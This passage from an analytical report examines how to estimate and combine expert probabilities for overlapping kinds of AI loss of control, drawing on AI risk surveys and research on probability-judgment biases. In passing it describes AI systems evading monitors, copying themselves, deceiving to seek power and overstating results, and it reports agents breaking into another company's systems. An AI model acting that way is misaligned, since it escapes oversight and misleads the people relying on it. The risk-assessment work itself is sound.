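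Multiplying the chances of avoiding several outcomes has the same problem. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against doing this for human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence unless the three outcomes are independent. If the chance of avoiding each one were 90%, multiplying would give about a 73% chance of avoiding all three. The true figure would be 90% if the outcomes always occurred together, or 70% if no two ever did.

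They also say that nobody can directly combine estimates that use different time horizons or assume different starting events. Correcting for overlap cannot fix a total that adds the probability of takeover by 2100 to the probability of over-reliance by 2030.

### Expected harm and the case for spending

Double counting can also exaggerate the expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. Suppose takeover would do 1,000 units of harm and active evasion without takeover would do 10. In the worked example, where every takeover also counts as active evasion, the expected harm is 4% × 1,000 plus 26% × 10, or 42.6 units.

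If two teams wrote separate chapters, the takeover team might report 40 units. The evasion team might report 42.6, counting every future with active evasion, including those that end in takeover. Each number would be right for its own category, but a minister who added them would get 82.6, nearly twice the true figure.

Expected harms can sometimes be added, though. If over-reliance costs money through lost skills and active evasion costs money through security breaches, the two costs can be added even if both occur in the same future. Counting the same harm under both headings is a mistake. If two problems make each other worse, adding the harm each would cause alone gives too low a total.

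Public health has long faced the same problem with overlapping causes of death. Epidemiologists estimate the share of deaths from a disease that would not have happened without a given risk factor. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites a global study's 2017 estimates for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, even before any other cause is counted.

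One death can have several causes. Someone who smoked and drank heavily and died of cancer might have avoided it by giving up either, so the death counts towards both totals. Some risk factors also work through others. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of physical inactivity, which affects the heart partly through obesity and blood pressure. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* therefore warns that researchers generally can't add up the shares for different risk factors.

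*Disease Attribution* divides the deaths again, attributing 41.9% to the five factors acting separately, about 33% to combinations of them, and 25.4% to other causes. These shares add up to 100%, but they rely on assumptions. Multiplying together the shares of deaths *not* due to each factor gives the 25.4%. The same calculation gave a 30% chance of avoiding all four notions if they are independent. A similar correction for AI would need evidence about how the categories are related.

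Spending decisions depend on why the notions overlap as well as how much. Suppose any future with oversight erosion, over-reliance or both involves 100 units of harm. With the figures from the worked example, expected harm is 45 units. Someone might credit a programme to prevent oversight erosion with averting 25 units, and one to prevent over-reliance with averting 40. The two claims add up to 65 units, which is more than the total expected harm.

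Preventing only oversight erosion would save just 5 units if over-reliance stayed as likely as before, because the other 20 units would still be lost to over-reliance. The benefit of preventing only over-reliance depends on why the two occur together. If competition causes both, oversight would still erode in 25% of futures, and the programme would save 20 units. If over-reliance causes the erosion whenever both occur, preventing it would prevent that erosion too and save 40 units. The probability that both occur is 20% in either case, so a government choosing between the programmes would also need to ask experts what causes the overlap.

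## What have surveys found when they asked about AI risks separately?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to give separate probabilities for 24 AI risks. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question asking for a single probability covering both human extinction and permanent disempowerment. Neither survey gives a probability for each kind of loss of control, but they show the problems that can arise when people estimate overlapping risks separately and the information lost when risks are combined.

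### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person, and it clears up some disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

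Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. About four in five came from North America or Europe.

The 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which had collected 1,725 risk descriptions from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. The categories range from toxic content and environmental harm to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

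For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The question, which the research group MIT FutureTech published with the results, was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the named risk between 2025 and 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any of ten criteria, including more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. If a risk might cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any type reached.

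Experts answered under two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. All the probabilities are therefore conditional on a scenario, and the study doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies for *pragmatic mitigations*.

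### What the experts estimated

On average, experts saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself, would lead to catastrophic harm by late 2030 under business as usual. This was the highest figure for any risk, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and concentration of power at 18.0%. Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the figure for AI pursuing its own goals by 8 points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. Of the 24 risks, 18 had an average of at least 10%, and the other six were above 5%.

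The order of the top few risks means little. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap almost entirely. These intervals measure how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

The table lists the risks closest to the four notions of loss of control. Some entries are ranges because they are inferred from two overall results. Even with mitigations, every risk stayed at 5% or more, and only five stayed above 10%.

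| Risk in the study | Closest notion | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts in this area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | Takeover, active evasion | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Active evasion, in part | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | Over-reliance | Above 5% | 5–10% | 111 |
| Loss of human agency | Over-reliance | Above 5% | 5–10% | 127 |
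| Lack of transparency | Oversight erosion | Above 5% | 5–10% | 163 |
| Governance failure | Oversight erosion | About 14% | 5–10% | 155 |

Saeri and colleagues ranked the 24 risks by average severity, and over-reliance came 20th. That ranking does not reliably show which risks are most likely to cause catastrophe, because the average also includes lower levels of harm. For example, false information was among the five most severe risks with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while AI pursuing its own goals ranked below the top five with a chance of about 17%.

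Experts also seem to have worried about over-reliance more than that rank suggests. When all 272 could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, over-reliance came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially salient, or may care about things that the severity scale misses. They also point out that a security failure crossing one of the thresholds may be easier to picture than a gradual social change doing so. If so, the scale would tend to understate passive loss of control relative to active. For example, a country whose doctors slowly lost the ability to practise without AI might suffer a great deal without any single event that looked like a catastrophe.

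### Catastrophic harm is not the same as loss of control

The figures in the table are all probabilities of harm, not of losing control of AI. The probability of losing control can be higher or lower.

An AI agent that escaped monitoring for a month without doing any damage would be a clear case of active evasion, but the study would count it as negligible harm. AI systems could also pursue the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe without taking over anything. For example, millions of purchasing agents could learn to overstate the savings they had made, and companies could lose $100 billion before noticing. That would meet the study's threshold for catastrophic financial loss, even if the companies could switch the agents off the same day. The 17% for AI pursuing its own goals therefore can't serve as an estimate for takeover.

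The experts who rated this risk appear to have had different events in mind. In their comments, some doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. Others expected sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or billions in losses from many agents that each went slightly wrong. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and that misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the risks for which past events provided the least evidence. Some of this is real disagreement about the future, which several rounds of discussion can reveal but not remove. Some may also arise because a broad category allows each expert to imagine a different disaster.

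The categories don't match the four notions closely either. The study's over-reliance category includes both emotional attachment to chatbots and dependence on AI in a medical emergency. No category corresponds to oversight erosion as a whole. Lack of transparency covers the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do, and governance failure covers regulation that can't keep up, but neither describes a company whose staff have too much AI-written code to review.

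The experts also answered before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of another company's systems. Their estimates for evasion and misalignment might be different now.

### Where the 24 risks overlap

Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that they classed harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that the two categories overlap in practice, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong under both.

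According to the same footnote, the taxonomy's creators put each risk in the most relevant category without treating the categories as mutually exclusive. But according to the study's supplementary material, they designed the taxonomy to be mutually exclusive and to cover everything. The footnote is the better guide to the probabilities, because the experts were estimating the chances of future events, and one event can fit several categories even if it is easy to give each written description just one.

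AI pursuing its own goals overlaps even more with dangerous capabilities. The study's definition of AI pursuing its own goals mentions systems that use "dangerous capabilities" such as manipulation and deception to seek power, and its definition of dangerous capabilities mentions misaligned AI systems as one cause of harm. If a misaligned system deceived its developers and then killed two million people, experts in both areas could include that outcome in their own estimates.

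If the same experts had produced both averages, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the two risks would be between 21.5% and about 38.5%, which is the sum of the averages. The definitions suggest that it would be much nearer 21.5%, so adding the averages would probably overstate it.

Some of the other risks cause harm mainly by making further risks worse. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race in which companies or states release unsafe, error-prone systems. An unsafe system would have to cause harm in some particular way, such as by helping with a cyberattack or pursuing the wrong goal, so most catastrophes from competition would also count under another heading. Governance failure is similar. For example, a company might rush out a model to beat a rival, regulators might not have the staff to test it, and the model might turn out to be misaligned and good at hacking.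 If it then caused a global infrastructure collapse, that one disaster could count towards at least four of the study's probabilities. The words "to occur from" leave each expert to decide how directly a risk has to cause the harm.

### What a total above 200% means

Eighteen risks have likelihoods of 10% or more and six have likelihoods above 5%, which add up to more than 210%. The study's more exact figures raise the total to about 260%: 89.9% from the five most severe risks, about 31 points from governance failure and AI pursuing its own goals combined, at least 110 from the other 11 risks at 10% or more, and at least 30 from the last six. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the total would be more than 150%.

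Probabilities that add up to more than 100% across the survey do not show that the experts thought the categories overlapped, because experts rated only the areas in which they said they had expertise. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 areas, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If every expert had rated every risk and given consistent answers, a total above 100% would imply overlap, since one person's probabilities can exceed 100% only if the categories overlap.

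Suppose a smaller study had 24 specialists, one for each risk. Each specialist thinks their own risk has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 23 have no chance. The published figures would add up to 240%, yet every specialist would put the chance of a catastrophe from any of the risks at 10%. Every specialist would also regard the categories as exclusive, since they think only one of them can lead to catastrophe.

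The real experts were less extreme than this, but Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. The high total may therefore come partly from overlap and partly from adding up the views of different groups of worried specialists. The definitions and the footnote prove that the categories overlap, while the total shows only that the 24 figures are not shares of one whole.

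It also gives little indication of the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. Suppose that 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10%, six had exactly 5%, and all were independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be about 89%. But if the risks overlapped as much as possible, the study's figures would allow a probability as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities and the highest for any single risk. That minimum applies only to the 120 experts who rated dangerous capabilities, because the others might have given that risk a lower figure.

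In another footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn against taking the results to mean that experts see a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because the study did not assess this and catastrophes are probably correlated. The warning is right, but it means the study does not estimate the probability that a government might most want to know.

The study's data are public, so anyone can add up the probabilities that one expert gave for the risks that person rated. This is a better test of overlap than the overall total. If the probabilities add up to more than 100%, either the expert thought some catastrophes would belong to more than one category or the answers were inconsistent. But the test can't show which catastrophes the expert expected to coincide, or how often, because the survey asked about each risk separately.

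It would have helped to ask all 272 experts how likely it was that *any* of the risks would cause a catastrophe. The researchers could have done this because every expert, whatever their expertise, chose their top concerns from the full list. The answers would have given a likelihood for at least one of the risks causing a catastrophe, without requiring any joint probabilities. But the question would have lengthened an already long survey, in which experts rated up to 24 risks under two scenarios and then judged how vulnerable seven types of organisation or person and 14 industries were.

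### What happened when a news outlet reported the figures

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) shows how easily readers can accidentally combine separate figures. The article opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions in the next five years. This appears to merge the figures for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%).

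Each of these is roughly one in five, but the chance of one *or* the other could be from 21.5% to 42.5%. That combined chance is about one in five only if the two risks overlap almost completely. The experts were estimating the chance that such capabilities will cause catastrophic harm, but the article makes one in five sound like the chance that AI will *gain* them. It also mentions millions of deaths, although a $100 billion loss with no deaths would have counted too.

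Later in the article, Axios lists the five highest-ranked risks with their separate percentages and explains that a catastrophe could be financial. The errors come from trying to turn several figures into one memorable sentence. Publishing separate likelihoods without a total would encourage journalists to work out their own, and readers might remember only that total.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary for the public, avoids this by reporting that 18 of the 24 risks each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. It is accurate, but its main findings don't mention that these chances overlap or that the study has no combined figure. That explanation is in the footnote to the paper, which far fewer people will see.

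### One question for two outcomes: the 2023 survey

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI reached about ten times as many people as the Delphi study. In one question, respondents estimated how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

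The median estimate was 5%, which means at least half of the researchers gave that figure or less. Some gave much higher figures, which pulled the mean up to 16%. A headline could accurately report either number, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

This question asks for the probability of at least one of two outcomes, so a future in which AI first disempowers people and later drives them extinct counts only once. But readers can't tell how much of the answer applies to each outcome. A researcher who said 5% might have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment without extinction, or the reverse.

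The answer can't serve as an estimate for takeover either. It includes extinction caused by a terrorist who used AI to design a virus, even if no AI system ever acted against human control, and it leaves out a takeover that people reversed after ten years. Because the question has no deadline, the answer also can't be compared directly with estimates for 2030.

The survey asked about extinction in several differently worded questions, and 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers answered this one. Comparing the answers can show whether researchers give higher or lower estimates when the danger is described more narrowly. But subtracting one median from another doesn't give the probability of the futures that only one question covers. Even if the same people answer both questions, the two medians may come from different people. If different people answer them, part of the gap may also come from who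 happened to receive which question.

Small differences between questions can change the answers a great deal, as the same survey's forecasts about technology show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap is reasonable because businesses take time to adopt technology that already works, but a gap of 69 years is harder to explain that way. The paper also reports that framing the same event differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Experts asked separately about "takeover" and "disempowerment" might likewise give different figures for reasons that have little to do with the two events.

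The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents answered in 2023, although it was still the most recent large survey of its kind when Sarma and colleagues wrote their report for the research organisation RAND in early 2026. Estimates in this field can change quickly. The survey's median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey from the year before.

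In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put an adapted version of the extinction question to people attending a talk at Harvard by Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Even the median before the talk was ten times the researchers' median.

The difference can't all come from new evidence about AI. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the revised question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. It also offered seven ranges to choose from, while the researchers had typed in a number. Because these all changed at once, the two surveys can't show how much each one mattered. An assessment that repeats its questions every year should therefore keep the wording and the group of experts as stable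 as it can.

### Comparing the results with forecasting tournaments

The Delphi figures are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the chances of future events and explain their reasoning to one another. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The highest is about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities.

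Much of the gap may come from different definitions of a catastrophe. One tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was one million, or none if the financial or political damage was large enough. The participants also differed. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, and acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record of accuracy do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those on forecasting websites, but the two differed by up to a factor of ten, which is as large as the difference between 2% and 20%.

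The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also estimated a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. Like the 2023 survey's 5%, this is already a total for every way AI might cause the outcome. It doesn't give the probability of at least one kind of loss of control, because people could permanently lose control and still survive.

A survey could ask experts for the likelihood of each kind of catastrophe and the likelihood that at least one happens, then check whether the answers are consistent. But the result depends on how researchers summarise the answers, because medians may not add up even when each expert's own answers do. Suppose three experts consider two catastrophes, A and B, that can't both happen. The first gives 30% to A and 0% to B, the second gives 0% to A and 30% to B, and the third gives 0% to both. The median is 0% for each catastrophe but 30% for at least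 one happening, because two of the three experts give that a 30% chance.

Averages don't have this problem as long as the same experts answer every question. In the example, the average is 10% for A, 10% for B and 20% for at least one. An assessment that published only medians could appear to contradict itself, and readers might blame the experts even though each expert's answers were consistent.

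## Why do experts find joint probabilities hard to give?

The three imaginary experts in the last example gave consistent answers, but real people often give probabilities that can't all be right, especially when one event is part of another or might cause it. The four notions of loss of control are related in both ways. Psychologists have studied these mistakes for decades, mostly with questions about patients, cars and politics, and their findings suggest what mistakes AI experts could make on a form that asked about all four notions.

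### When a detailed story seems likelier

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how well each statement fits Linda, not how many possibilities it covers.

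Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To test this, the researchers gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 specialists in internal medicine to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. For a woman with a blood clot in her lung, the list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair as more likely than the unusual symptom alone, though a pair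 can never be more likely than either of its parts.

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. An invasion was a believable reason for a break in relations, so mentioning it made the break seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate for both events together.

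AI experts could easily make the same mistake. They might give a higher probability to "An AI system disables its monitors, copies itself to rented servers and seizes power" than to "AI systems seize power", although the first is only one way for the second to happen. If a form described takeover vividly and active evasion in a single dry line, some experts might rate takeover as more likely than evasion. Assessors could reduce this risk by describing all four notions in similar detail and having each expert answer all four questions side by side. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated only the risks in their own areas, so many had no chance to compare two overlapping risks.

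Asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. When students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% made this mistake. The share was 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

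Assessors could similarly ask experts to imagine 100 futures and say how many include a takeover. This may work less well than it did with the health survey, because the men in a survey are real people whom someone could count. Other psychologists argue that counts help mainly because "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", while "how many" has only one. If they are right, some apparent errors are misunderstandings that clearer wording would prevent.

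### Listing possibilities makes them seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. *Unpacking* a broad description into specific possibilities usually raises the probability people give it. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" seems more likely than "death from a natural cause", although both describe the same event.

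Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack and asked each physician for the probability of just one of four outcomes. The average was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. Each average was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

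The physicians' estimates added up to more than 100% because each physician saw one outcome spelled out while the other three stayed vague. The physicians were not simply exaggerating whatever they were asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues also gave the case to 149 medical students, but with only two possible outcomes. Students who estimated the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay said 78% on average, and those who estimated his chance of dying there said 21%, for a total of 99%.

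The physicians' four outcomes could not overlap, yet their probabilities still added up to well over 100%. This is another reason not to infer overlap from the Delphi study's total of about 260%.

Unpacking a category also makes people less likely to overlook what is in it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford to give probabilities for the diagnosis of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", to which they gave 50%. The others saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

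An assessment that replaced one question about loss of control with four would therefore probably get a higher overall figure, even after correctly subtracting every overlap. Some of that increase could be an improvement, because the list might remind a specialist in takeover that hospitals could come to depend on AI. But the physicians in Tel Aviv moved further from the truth. Other experiments have found the opposite effect, in which listing unlikely examples of an event can make the whole event seem less likely.

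*Support Theory* also reports that spelling out the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability. A form that lists four ways to lose control and no ways to keep it is therefore lopsided. Assessors could balance the form by mentioning, for example, that monitoring might catch dangerous behaviour in time, or that hospitals might keep training staff to work without AI.

Asking experts directly for the chance that at least one of the four happens could avoid the problem. But Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone. Participants seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods, rather than misreading the question as "A or B, but not both". Someone who averaged 40% for over-reliance and 4% for takeover would put the chance of at least one at 22%, when it can't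 be below 40%. A form could prevent this by showing experts their own highest figure next to the question.

### What the list leaves out

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches, including a weak battery, vandalism and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group saw a version with three branches missing.

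The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they gave that branch only about half as many cases as it should have had. People without the mechanics' experience did worse, raising the branch's share from about 8% to 14% when it should have reached 47%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not fully allow for what was missing.

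In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes left out of a fault tree. People might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs under, or might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. All three could affect AI experts, particularly the second, because the boundaries between the four notions are blurred.

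Experts who had just read the loss of control section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which leaves out the passive kind, might give that kind too little weight when asked about loss of control in general. Adding "any other way" to the form would help only partly, because the mechanics had a branch like that too and still gave too little weight to what was left out.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. So a form that listed "hiding from monitors" and "resisting shutdown" separately would probably produce a higher total for active evasion than a form with one line for both. Whoever writes the list can change the answers without giving the experts any new information about AI.

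### The pull of equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, a bias called *partition dependence*. Fox and Clemen found that knowing more about the subject weakens this bias, but that even leading experts in decision analysis are prone to it.

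*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses an example from earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich. When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, which suggests a starting point of one in two. When asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, which suggests one in seven. Both questions describe the same event, but people's answers leaned towards one in two for the first and one in seven for the second.

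*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a person's probability estimate as a weighted average of the probability their evidence supports and an equal share for each possibility. Suppose an expert's evidence supports a 4% chance of takeover, and the expert gives the equal share a weight of 20%. On a yes-or-no question, the equal share is 50%, so the expert answers 80% × 4% + 20% × 50%, or 13.2%. On a form with five exclusive categories, including takeover, the equal share is 20%, so the answer falls to 7.2%.

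Asking experts for the probability of every combination of the four notions would not remove the bias. If takeover always involves active evasion, there are 12 possible combinations, and four of them include takeover. Dividing the probability equally among the combinations would give takeover a third, and the same expert's answers would give it about 9.9%. The bias distorts estimates of rare events most, and takeover is probably the rarest of the four.

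The Delphi study is open to the same problem. It offered five levels of harm, so an equal share for catastrophic harm would have been 20%. Partition dependence would have pushed low estimates up towards 20%, although the averages can't show by how much. This effect does not explain why forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, because the equal share on a yes-or-no question is even higher, at 50%.

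### Ways to ask about dependence

Experts with sound probabilities for each separate event would still need a way to say how the events are related. The table shows four ways to ask about over-reliance and oversight erosion, using the figures from the earlier example (40% for over-reliance, 25% for oversight erosion, and 20% for both).

| Way of asking | Question | Answer in the example | Answers that 40% and 25% allow |
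|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | If there is over-reliance, how likely is oversight erosion? | 50% | 0% to 62.5% |
| Joint probability | How likely is it that both happen? | 20% | 0% to 25% |
| Correlation | How strongly do they go together, from −1 to 1? | 0.47 | −0.47 to 0.71 |
| Ranking | Which pairs of events are most closely linked? | A place in the order | Any place |

The last column shows how easily experts can contradict themselves. An expert who gives over-reliance a 40% chance and oversight erosion a 25% chance might reasonably feel that over-reliance would make oversight erosion 70% likely. But that implies a 28% chance of both happening (70% of 40%), which is more than the 25% chance of oversight erosion overall. Ranking the links avoids such contradictions but doesn't show how strong each one is.

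*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of assessing dependence in two experiments. Asking people directly for a correlation was more accurate than the other methods, and people found it easier. It was also not prone to mathematically inconsistent answers, unlike some of the alternatives. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates from several experts, or from several ways of asking the same expert, can make them more accurate still, though each added expert or method helps less than the one before.

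Asking for correlations works less well for rare yes-or-no events. For two such events, the correlation is

[P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] ÷ √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))].

If takeover has a probability of 4%, active evasion has a probability of 30%, and every takeover involves evasion, the correlation between them is only 0.31. That is the highest value these probabilities allow, because most futures with evasion have no takeover. An expert who knew that every takeover involves evasion would probably want to give a correlation close to 1. Experts could much more easily give the right answer, 100%, if asked what share of takeovers would involve active evasion. Correlations are probably better suited to things that vary by degree, such as the share of code changes that nobody reviews and the share of doctors who can still work without AI.

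*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on asking experts about dependence. It concludes that there is extensive guidance on eliciting one uncertain quantity but very little on eliciting several that depend on one another. No method suits every case, and the best question depends partly on how much work it makes for the experts, how consistent their answers are likely to be, and how easily assessors can combine the answers or use them in a model.

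### Asking in causal order

One remedy is to ask experts about causes before effects. An expert could estimate the probability of over-reliance, then of oversight erosion with and without over-reliance, then of active evasion in each of the four resulting situations. Takeover would come last, and if it always involves active evasion, it would add only four questions, for a total of 11.

The number of questions falls further if some events have no direct effect on others. Suppose the expert thinks that over-reliance affects active evasion only by weakening oversight, and that over-reliance does not change the probability of takeover once we know whether oversight has eroded and whether there is active evasion. The expert then needs to answer only seven questions. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events with arrows for the direct links, together with a set of conditional probabilities for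 each event.

In the worked example, oversight erosion has a probability of 50% with over-reliance and about 8% without it. Active evasion has a probability of 48% with oversight erosion and 24% without it. Using only these links gives a 58.2% chance of at least one of the four notions, close to the 58% from the fuller set of answers. The shortcut works here because the invented answers happen to fit it. It could mislead if, for example, over-reliance also gave AI systems more chances to evade control where oversight was still strong.

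When two problems each contribute to the other, as weak oversight and evasion do, assessors could ask about them at alternating dates, for example oversight in 2030, evasion in 2032 and oversight again in 2034. However, each extra date adds questions for the experts to answer.

A causal order may also encourage the kind of reasoning that misled the forecasters in Istanbul. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier work showing that a strong causal link can distort people's conditional probabilities. They think that breaking a problem into parts and calculating the result gives some protection, but that people still rely on intuition to estimate the parts.

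### Fewer links and wider ranges

Assessors could instead ask about only the most important links and treat the rest as absent. In the worked example, if takeover is part of active evasion and the other three notions are independent, the probability of at least one is 68.5%. Adding only the link between over-reliance and oversight erosion lowers this to 61.5%, much closer to 58%.

The links to keep are therefore those between common events, which are not always the strongest. Leaving a link out also means assuming it is zero, and readers may not notice this assumption.

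Experts who can't give an exact figure could give a range. Suppose an expert can say only that over-reliance and oversight erosion will both happen in 10% to 22% of futures. The chance of at least one of those two is then between 43% and 55%. If active evasion has a 30% chance and its overlap with them is unknown, the chance of at least one of the four is between 43% and 85%. An exact figure of 20% would have given 45% to 75%.

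Such a wide range may accurately reflect what the expert knows, but it gives a government little to plan with. Tversky and Kahneman describe a good forecast as a compromise between a single figure, which is sure to be wrong, and a range too wide to be very informative. Ranges must also be consistent with one another. If takeover always involves active evasion, the top of the range for takeover can't be above the top of the range for evasion.

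### Repairing inconsistent answers

When answers do contradict each other, assessors can replace them with the nearest consistent set. Suppose an expert gives 6% to takeover and 4% to active evasion, under definitions that make every takeover a case of evasion. The *least-squares* method looks for new figures, *t* for takeover and *e* for evasion, that make

(*t* − 6)² + (*e* − 4)²

as small as possible while keeping *t* no higher than *e*. The solution is 5% for both, because lowering one figure and raising the other by a point each gives a total of 2. Moving only one of them, to get 4% for both or 6% for both, would give 4.

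The repaired answers are consistent but hard to believe. If takeover and active evasion both have a probability of 5%, then evasion without takeover has a probability of zero, so an AI system evading its controls would always end in takeover. Hardly any expert would accept that, because OpenAI's agents have already evaded their controls without taking over.

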